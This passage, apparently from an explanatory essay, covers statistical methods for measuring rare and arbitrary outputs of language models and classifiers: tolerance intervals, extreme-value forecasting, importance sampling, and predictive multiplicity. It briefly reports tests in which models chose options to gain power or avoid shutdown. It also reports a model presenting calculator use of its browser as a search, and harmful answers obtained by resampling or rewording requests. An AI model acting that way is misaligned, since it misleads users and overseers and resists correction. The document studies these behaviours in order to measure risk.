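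A two-sided tolerance interval needs 93 runs to cover 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence. This is more than the 39 runs needed for a 95% chance of covering the next output, because the guarantee is stronger. The 95% chance for the next output is an average over both the possible next outputs and the possible sets of 39 runs the auditor could have drawn. Some sets give a wider range of payments than others, so although the range contains 95% of the distribution on average, about one test in 20 gives a range that contains less than 88%.

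| Runs | Chance that the next output falls within the range | Confidence that the range holds at least 95% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 95% | 59% |
| 93 | 98% | 95% |

The choice between conformal prediction and a tolerance interval depends on how many future runs the range has to cover. A customer receives one decision on her complaint, so conformal prediction suits her case because its guarantee is about the next output. If the bank plans to process the same standard request thousands of times, a range computed from an unlucky sample would miss too many of the outputs, and a tolerance interval limits that risk.

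With ten further runs, the probability that all of them fall within the range drops to 63%. This is the probability that the lowest and highest of the 49 payments are both among the first 39 (39/49 × 38/48).

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the server's load affects all 40 runs in the same way, they aren't independent, but their order may still carry no information. In that case, the guarantee for the next output holds, but the calculation behind the tolerance interval doesn't. If the auditor tests at night and the bank decides the next morning, the bank's run differs systematically from the auditor's and the guarantee fails.

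The bank could prevent this by making 40 runs together and choosing one at random as the customer's decision. The range of the other 39 would then contain her payment with probability at least 95%, whatever the server was doing at the time.

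## Estimating rare outputs at the scale of deployment

A customer mostly cares about the decision on her own complaint, but the bank answers thousands of complaints. Suppose each of 100,000 complaints has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a reply that reveals another customer's balance. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one reveals a balance is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or 63%. An auditor who ran 1,000 of these complaints once each would have a 99% chance of seeing no such reply.

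### Three measures of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the risk in a deployment with n inputs in three ways, all based on the per-case rate of each input:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest per-case rate among the n inputs.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs with a per-case rate above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if the system answers each input once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

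Two invented systems show why the bank might want all three. In system A, each of the 100,000 complaints has a rate of 1 in 100,000. In system B, one complaint has a rate of 63% and the rest have a rate of zero.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

The bank could repair system B by finding the one dangerous complaint and sending similar complaints to a human. System A has no such complaint, so the bank would have to check the replies instead.

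### Certificates for a population of prompts

The bank can calculate the aggregate risk without knowing the rate for each complaint. If the n complaints are random draws from a population with an average rate of r, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, however much the rates vary.

Chaudhary and colleagues put a confidence interval on such an average using Lumos, a programming language for describing a population of prompts. The user stores the building blocks of the prompts in a graph, and the program turns random parts of the graph into text or images. To test long conversations, for example, the user can link questions with similar meanings, so that a random path through the graph becomes a conversation.

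One test used prompts showing driving scenes with a right turn in rainy weather. It found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, gave a safe answer at most 10% of the time. Another test combined sampled prompts with BEAVER's bounds for each prompt. It found that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to elicit it.

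The auditor can show that failures are this common with few runs, but needs far more to show that they are rare enough for a large deployment. The average rate has to be below about 1 in 2 million to keep the aggregate risk over 100,000 complaints below 5%. To show this with the zero-failure bound, the auditor would need 5.8 million clean runs, 58 times the number of complaints.

The certificate also applies only to the population the user described. OpenAI avoids this problem by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed a reply and had the model due for release write a new one. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting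 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But in these experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Extrapolating from the highest rates

Jones and colleagues try to predict the results of a large deployment from a much smaller test, even if the behaviour is still rare on every test input. Their method uses the way the highest rates grow as the number of inputs increases:

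1. Estimate the per-case rate p of every test input.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of its rarity. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score has a rarity of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest has a rarity of 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to the size of the deployment and convert the score there back into a rate.

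Suppose the highest rate is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 complaints and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000 complaints. A straight line on the converted scale means that every tenfold increase in the number of complaints multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4.

| Complaints | Highest rate as a power of ten | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25 | 0.56% |
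| 100,000 | 10^−1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast for 100,000 complaints is therefore about 2%. If the bank assumed that the highest rate grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in complaints, it would predict 10% for 100,000 complaints and an impossible 1,000% for ten million. The double logarithm prevents this because every score converts back into a rate between 0 and 1.

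The same line gives the other two measures. It reaches a rate of 10% at about 6.6 million complaints, so about 1 complaint in 6.6 million has a rate above 10%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing random rates, using the test results for ordinary inputs and the extended line for the rarest ones. In this example, the riskiest 1% of complaints alone would give a 42% chance of at least one occurrence among 100,000 complaints, although the worst single complaint has a rate of only about 2%.

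The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in large samples approaches one of three forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form partly because a model's prediction error follows a similar law as training continues. This analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove that the scores follow one.

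### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for tens or hundreds of thousands of them. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before alignment tuning. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, or a keyword in it, instead of the probability that it would give any harmful answer.

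They compared their method with a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

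For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so this one tends to overestimate risk, but its underestimates would still give a developer false reassurance.

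A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were wrong by 17 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power or avoid being shut down. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely one, the method's error was 14 points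 and the baseline's was 18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. The tests also covered only deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day.

### Making rare outputs common

A forecast needs measured rates, and measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes many runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already studied a simpler version of this problem. They estimated how likely a random input is to make a model produce a particular next token under greedy decoding, so only the input was random. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, and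 they checked the estimates against runs on 4.3 billion random inputs. That check was feasible only because the models were tiny, with one to four layers.

Their most successful approach was importance sampling. It draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then gives each result a weight to correct for the change:

weight = probability under the original distribution ÷ probability under the altered distribution

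The estimate is the total weight of the runs in which the event occurs, divided by the number of runs. Suppose an altered model reveals a balance in one run out of ten, and every such reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 runs of the altered model, the auditor would see about 50 of these replies, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If she ran the original model 500 times, she would have a 95% chance of seeing no such replies.

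Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extending it to rare outputs. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. They still consider it promising, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

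Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the replies to one fixed request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal values in a direction associated with harmful answers. On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs. A single run can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once when 10,000 ordinary samples were drawn for each request.

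These estimates could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used, which miss harmful answers that are worded differently and so make the measured rates too low. Importance sampling is correct on average, but it can underestimate the rates too, because most tests will miss any of the original model's harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely produces. It also requires access to the model's weights.

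Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the prompts and the replies. They estimate how often a random prompt leads to an extremely long reply, which is expensive for the provider. Their method, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets a cut-off.
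2. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again, and undo any change that makes the reply shorter than the cut-off.
3. Repeat with a higher cut-off each time, until at least 10% of the replies reach the target length.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of the replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and the same number of ordinary runs would have produced about one such reply.

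Checking these methods also takes a lot of computation. One test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 ordinary samples to obtain a reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. The output occurred only 13 times in those samples, so its true probability could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

### When a forecast is too low

Forecasts depend on test inputs coming from the same population as deployment inputs. If the bank lets its system handle a new, riskier type of dispute, a forecast based on overdraft complaints will be too low. Eshra and colleagues generate their population of prompts with a small second model, and choosing a different one changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They therefore don't treat their results as estimates of how often long replies occur in real use.

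Real traffic seems to change less between models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues estimate that changes in users' conversations alone would have thrown their predictions off by at most a factor of about 2.5. Their largest actual error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and found 35.2, probably mainly because their test software didn't match the live service. A representative sample of inputs is therefore not enough if the system runs differently in the test than in live use.

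The ten highest scores must also be far enough into the tail to follow its limiting form. Suppose 1 complaint in 20,000 mentions a joint account, and the system reveals a balance in half of those cases. A test with 1,000 complaints has a 95% chance of including no joint-account complaints, in which case the line would be based entirely on other complaints. A deployment with 100,000 complaints would include five joint-account complaints on average and have a 92% chance of at least one violation.

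Even without such a hidden group, the scores may follow one of the other two limiting forms. If they have a heavy tail, the highest rates eventually rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If they have an upper limit, the forecast is too high. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks to avoid false conclusions about which form the scores follow. Safety training may not solve the problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

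The formula for aggregate risk treats every reply as an independent draw. Suppose the 100,000 complaints consist of only 1,000 different texts, each sent by 100 customers, and the server always gives the same reply to the same text. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 per text, the chance of at least one violation falls from 63% to 1%, but any violation reaches 100 customers. The expected number of affected customers is one in both cases. A forecast that assumes independence therefore overestimates the chance of any violation and underestimates how many customers are affected if one occurs.

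Finally, the forecast assumes that users don't adapt their inputs to the model. The simulated attackers in the tests by Jones and colleagues never reacted to a refusal, but real attackers can try again. If a request gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, someone who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request can raise the chance much more. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewrite. If someone posts such a wording online, thousands of people may copy it, and a test based on last month's requests would probably not include it.

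## When a variable decision is an arbitrary one

Suppose the bank replaces its language model with a simple classifier that draws no random numbers. Each complaint now gets the same remedy however often an auditor submits it. But a classifier trained on a slightly different set of old complaints might have been just as accurate overall and still have given this customer a different remedy. Her remedy would then depend on which complaints happened to be in the training set, and repeated runs can't reveal this because they all use the same trained model.

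### Equally accurate models that disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), call this predictive multiplicity. They start from a baseline model h*, the most accurate one, and consider every competing model h whose error rate R is at most a small amount ε higher. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives the definition as a formula. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if some model h meets both conditions:

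R(h) − R(h*) ≤ ε, and h(x) ≠ h*(x) for at least one person x

Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single competing model.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.

Suppose three classifiers each decide whether to pay on ten complaints. Each gets nine right, but A is wrong about the first complaint, B about the second and C about the third. If the bank uses A, switching to either of the others changes two decisions, so the discrepancy is 20%. Three complaints would be decided differently by at least one of the other two classifiers, so the ambiguity is 30%.

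The paper's best-known results come from COMPAS, a set of records on whether US defendants reoffended. Among models within one percentage point of the best, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. In a related data set on violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

These are worst-case measures. A person counts towards ambiguity even if only one competing model in a thousand disagrees about her. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure how often models disagree instead:

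1. Create 101 training sets by drawing records at random, with repeats, from the original one.
2. Train a model on each.
3. Give all 101 models the same test cases and calculate, for each case, the chance that two of the models agree.

They call this chance self-consistency. It is the agreement probability from earlier, but for two models instead of two runs. For random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, about half of the COMPAS test cases scored below 0.7. At 0.7, about 18 of the 101 models differ from the majority. Nearly a quarter of the cases scored close to 0.5, meaning the models split almost evenly.

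Cooper and colleagues don't require the models to be equally accurate, so weaker models may cause some of the disagreement. They also found almost the same self-consistency across racial groups in COMPAS, whereas the violent-crime data showed a large gap. The two results are compatible because they come from different data, and because a case adds as much to ambiguity when only a few models differ from the rest as when the models split evenly.

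### What happened to measured unfairness

Cooper and colleagues propose a majority vote that can abstain. The system issues the majority's prediction only if the case's self-consistency reaches a threshold, such as 0.75. With 101 models, that threshold requires at least 87 to agree. Almost half of the COMPAS cases would fail this test with random forests. In a two-stage version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of many models. These voters agree more often, so the system abstains less but makes more errors.

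They then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system predicted would. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simpler type of model, on COMPAS:

| System | White defendants | Other defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 12.6% | 14.7% | 2.1 |
| Vote with abstention | 8.4% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Two-stage vote with abstention | 11.1% | 12.9% | 1.8 |

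In the table, abstaining lowered the error rates of both groups but hardly changed the gap between them, which was already small on average. This supports a narrower claim than Cooper and colleagues' conclusion that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for arbitrariness. Individual models had very different gaps, so earlier studies that tested only a few models may have found large gaps by chance. The lower two rows also leave out everyone for whom the system made no prediction.

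A company could exploit this variation by training many models and publishing the results of the one with the smallest gap. It might need only one model. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), researchers have shown that design and evaluation choices can give the same model very different fairness scores.

### How much disagreement to expect

Changing only the seed used in training can change a diagnosis. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, 50 for each combination of data set and model design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The flip rate within a group ranged from 1.2% of images, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

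Calling some of these models "equally valid" is generous. Lockfisch and colleagues treat two models as equally good if the Clopper–Pearson intervals for their error rates overlap. The breast ultrasound test had only 156 images, so a model with a 17% error rate could count as equal to one with 7%. Comparing models image by image revealed some differences. For one design on CT scans, only 12% of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

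Some of the conflicting diagnoses therefore probably came from worse models. But a hospital could not easily have avoided those models, because accuracy on the validation images, which developers use to choose a model, was a poor guide to accuracy on the test images. A larger design made unanimous diagnoses more common where it was also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, neither changed much.

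Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a statistical tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia, such as parole, since 2009. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same result for 91% of people on average, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%.

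In theory, the agreement could have been much lower. If r of the 78 models are wrong about a person, r × (78 − r) of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree about that person. Suppose each model is wrong about 30% of people. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, about 23 models are wrong about each person, and two models agree only 57% of the time. The models always agree if they are all wrong about the same people, and the Catalan models were much closer to this situation.

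One likely reason is that Singh and Castillo accepted only models that met extra conditions, such as never raising a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. Their search also began from only ten starting solutions, so it may have missed models that disagree more. Agreement averaged 91%, but it was lower for a minority of people. If 70% of people have perfect agreement, the other 30% must average about 70%. Most of that minority had scores close to the cutoff between high and low risk.

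### Whether people pass the disagreement on

A person who makes the final decision may not follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university, with 19,545 applications. The researchers trained two models of similar accuracy, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Both models rated applicants from 1 to 10, but their ratings differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two ratings, chosen at random.

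Among applicants with two different ratings, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher one and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The result rules out effects much larger than one percentage point in either direction, but with an admission rate of about 4%, the higher rating could still have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

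The experiment can't show why the effect was so small. Officers may have paid little attention to the rating, or may have taken it seriously but ignored small differences. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and no rating automatically rejected anyone. The result is therefore weak evidence about a bank whose software issues the remedy itself.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

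The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person who receives it. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary", such as unpredictable or bound by no rule, and settle on one that fits complaints about algorithms best. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision is arbitrary if the decider's method serves the decider's own goals badly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will probably miss good candidates.
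2. Nobody has a general duty to others to pursue their own goals efficiently.
3. The employer therefore does not wrong a rejected candidate just by using a bad method. The employer does wrong her if the decision violates some other right, for instance because it discriminates by race or breaks a promise about the criteria.

The conclusion changes when many employers use the same method:

1. Exclusion from most jobs or loans does serious harm, and serious harm needs a justification.
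2. If many firms use the same model, or train their own models on similar data, the same people lose everywhere.
3. An arbitrary criterion offers no justification for this. Even a useful criterion may not justify so much harm.

Suppose ten employers each reject a qualified candidate with probability 0.2. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is 20%. Creel and Hellman therefore want firms to make their decisions less uniform, for example by picking at random from several accurate models for each decision. Each decision would be as arbitrary as before, but fewer people would be rejected by every employer.

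The claim that nobody owes others an efficient method is weakest where the decider already owes the person something. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that medicine is an exception because patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment. The overdraft complaint may be another, because if the bank charged the fee by mistake, it owes the customer $35. She also can't take her complaint to a competing bank, so it doesn't help her if other banks use different models.

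### The case for deliberate lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires chance. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something that others owe a person for reasons of fairness, such as need or merit:

1. Sometimes more people have a claim to a good than can receive it. Two equally ill patients may need the only available kidney.
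2. A fixed rule that gives the kidney to one of them ignores the other's equal claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance.
3. If equal claims require equal chances, a slightly weaker claim shouldn't reduce a person's chance to zero.
4. A fair procedure is therefore a lottery in which stronger claims have better chances.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 1% chance, a lottery weighted by those chances would give the kidney to the second patient one time in 100. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some of the places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff.

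Jain and colleagues used Swiss data on unemployed people to test how much allotting some places by lottery would worsen the selection. A quarter of the people could get help, and the aim was to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When a random forest picked the top quarter, 64.3% of the people it chose were in this group. They then retrained the model 11 times. Everyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place. A lottery allotted the remaining 32% of places, with each person's chance proportional to the number of versions that ranked them in the top quarter. With the lottery, the share fell only to 64.1%.

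In simulations with more than two deciders, a partial lottery lowered expected benefit by about 2% but cut the share of people whom every decider rejected by more than 20%. The size of that cut depends on the distribution of claims and the number of places.

The argument applies to scarce goods to which people have competing claims. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant separately. The same reasoning excludes most refunds. Paying one customer doesn't stop the bank from paying the next, so if it owes both of them money, it should pay both.

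A language model that samples its decisions does not automatically run a fair lottery. Its odds come from token probabilities, which may not reflect the strength of anyone's claim. Those odds can change when an engineer adjusts the temperature or a customer rewords her complaint. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes randomness that a developer deliberately introduces and controls from arbitrariness that nobody controls. A sampled remedy is usually closer to arbitrariness.

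Jain and colleagues argue that human inconsistency is no substitute for a lottery. Judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, but social biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

### Reasons, like cases and review

Legal writing on arbitrariness starts from what institutions owe the people they decide about. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes two complaints. The first is that the decider follows the rules inconsistently, so the result depends on when a person applies or who handles the file. The second is that there is no good reason for the rule itself. For example, a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is being arbitrary even though the rule is applied consistently.

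According to the chapter, consistency matters because people expect the same treatment as others like them unless there is a reason for a difference, and because they can't plan their lives around decisions they can't predict. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a hiring tool treats two equally good workers differently, it is simply less accurate than it could be, and they have already argued that nobody has a duty to be efficient.

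That reply is weaker when two customers send the bank exactly the same complaint, since they are alike in every way that could matter to the bank. If they get different remedies and only one remedy is right, at least one decision is wrong. If several remedies are acceptable, neither decision is necessarily wrong, but the bank has no reason to give for the difference.

According to the chapter, government decisions often need a rational basis, and rules that don't serve the government's stated goals can violate due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. Governments are held to this standard because citizens usually can't take their case to another government. Companies have no general legal duty of this kind, but few people would accept a lender who decided applications by flipping a coin, because it would show a lack of respect for something that matters so much to the applicant.

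Defenders of lotteries can accept this. In their examples, the decider uses chance only after examining everyone's claims and finding that they don't settle the matter, whereas the lender with the coin skips the examination.

Institutions also have to give reasons for their decisions and let people challenge them. The chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that we demand reasons from officials because we can't see into their minds. A model being hard to understand is therefore no excuse for not giving reasons. But a written reason proves little if the decision could easily have gone the other way. Marx and colleagues point out that an ambiguity of 44% means someone could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of the predictions. A language model that draws "no action" will explain why no action is right, but if another run had drawn the payment, it would have explained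 that just as fluently.

Software that applies a fixed rule avoids this kind of inconsistency but can make errors harder to correct. The chapter describes an automated system that assessed how much care sick people needed. Because one person was an amputee, an assessor recorded that they had no foot problems. A human reader could have noticed that this was absurd, but the form had no place for the explanation.

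Sampling also creates a legal problem. Some scholars think of software as a kind of law, because it sets rules that people can't avoid. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) argues that machine learning doesn't fit this view, since one program can produce a distribution of outcomes. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), includes this work and connects such variation to the legal meaning of arbitrariness.

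### Three ways to run the same model

The bank could draw a new sample from its language model for each complaint and say so openly, use one fixed seed for everyone, or run each complaint through the model 101 times and issue the most common remedy.

With open sampling, two customers who send the overdraft complaint get the same remedy only about a third of the time. This violates the requirement to treat like cases alike, but customers know that chance was involved and can object to it. The bank should not handle an appeal by running the model again, because that would only give the customer another random draw and reward whoever appeals most often.

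A fixed seed satisfies the demand for consistent rules in a narrow sense, because identical texts get identical remedies. But the seed is still the reason the customer got no payment. Ganesh and colleagues use the choice of a random seed as an example of an arbitrary choice, because developers can't tell in advance what effect it will have.

A majority vote is different because it can remove much of the chance. The table shows how often two decisions on the same case agree, if there are only two possible decisions:

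| Chance of payment in one run | Two single runs agree | Two votes of 101 runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 96% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 51% |

The vote works well unless the model is almost evenly split. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about votes between models, so they add the option to abstain. More runs would make the result in a close case more consistent, but it would then depend on a tiny difference in probability. With enough runs, a customer with a 0.51 probability of getting the payment would almost always get it and one with 0.49 almost never would, although a small change in wording could easily reverse their positions.

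With three possible outcomes, the result also depends on how the bank counts the votes, even if the model's probabilities stay the same. In the overdraft example, "no action" has a probability of 0.445, a corrected record 0.30 and a payment 0.255. With enough runs, "no action" wins a single vote among all three. But if the bank first asks whether the customer should get any remedy, "yes" wins with 0.555, and a vote between the two remedies then gives her a corrected record.

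For Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion, the vote is the worst of the three. Suppose a candidate sends the same application to ten employers who all use the same model and prompt, and one run invites her to an interview with probability 0.4:

| How the employers run the model | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| A new sample each time | 0.6% |
| The same fixed seed | 60% |
| A separate vote of 101 runs each | About 81% |

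The vote makes each employer's decisions more consistent, so the ten employers' decisions become more alike. This does no harm beyond the rejection itself if the model is right about her, but if the model is wrong, she has little chance with the other employers.

Fixing a seed therefore hides the draw without removing the arbitrariness, because it only makes one result permanent. A vote with a clear majority is better, because it shows that chance had little to do with this decision. But all 101 runs come from one model, and an equally accurate model might have produced a clear majority for the opposite decision. The medical models in the study by Lockfisch and colleagues gave conflicting diagnoses without any sampling. A decision can also have a clear majority without a good reason behind it, as in the example of the coach who prefers certain sneakers.

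### When to refer the case to a person

If neither a draw nor a vote can justify a decision, the system can decline to make it. Abstaining helps most clearly when the model is also likely to be wrong. On US census income data, Cooper and colleagues found that single models had an average error rate of 17%. With the abstaining vote, the error rate was 8% on the cases the system decided and would have been close to 40% on the cases it declined.

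The drawback of abstaining is the number of cases left for people to decide. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a system abstains whenever any competing model disagrees, its abstention rate equals the ambiguity. For COMPAS, that would be 44%. Requiring all 78 of the Catalan models to agree would send about 30% of prisoners to a human assessor without a prediction. Abstention rates can also differ between groups. In the census data, the system abstained more often for men.

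Unanimity doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that gave a diagnosis only if all the models in the group agreed. The diagnoses they gave were more often correct, but on X-rays the groups still agreed on some wrong ones. A rule that refers cases only when models disagree would miss these errors.

The case for referral also depends on the person deciding better, and the evidence Lee and colleagues review is mixed. In a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, staff who used their own judgement alongside an algorithm reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they selected for investigation from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail decision in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A person helps most when she can find information the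 model didn't have. For example, a complaints handler can check when the deposit arrived, which may settle the overdraft case without leaving it to chance.

When further investigation isn't possible, the institution can resolve the doubt in the person's favour. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, in line with the legal principle of ruling for the defendant when in doubt. Compared with a typical single model without the fairness search, the policy reduced false positives in the test data from 43% to 28% but raised false negatives from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracy rates for people who did and didn't reoffend stayed at about 70%. The policy probably benefited from a flaw in the training data, which left out people released recently who had not reoffended and so made the models overestimate risk.

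The bank can't copy this policy just by sampling its language model several times and choosing the best remedy for the customer. A single run on the overdraft complaint ends in a payment only 25.5% of the time, but at least one of ten runs would do so about 95% of the time. With enough runs, almost any complaint would lead to a payment, because the model gives nearly every decision some probability. The bank would have to set a minimum share of runs in which a remedy must appear to count as a serious possibility.

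An abstaining vote has a similar problem at its threshold. Suppose the bank issues a decision only if at least 87 of 101 runs agree, and each run has a 0.86 probability of recommending payment. If the vote were repeated on the same complaint, about 55% of votes would lead to a payment, and the other 45% would send the complaint to a member of staff. Chance would then determine who decides the customer's case. That is easier to justify than a random refusal, provided the staff member examines the complaint and doesn't just accept the model's recommendation.

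## What alignment evaluations should demand

A bank that puts decisions to a vote, or refers close cases to its staff, still has to test its system before customers use it. Developers similarly run alignment evaluations to check whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. Many of these evaluations run each prompt once.

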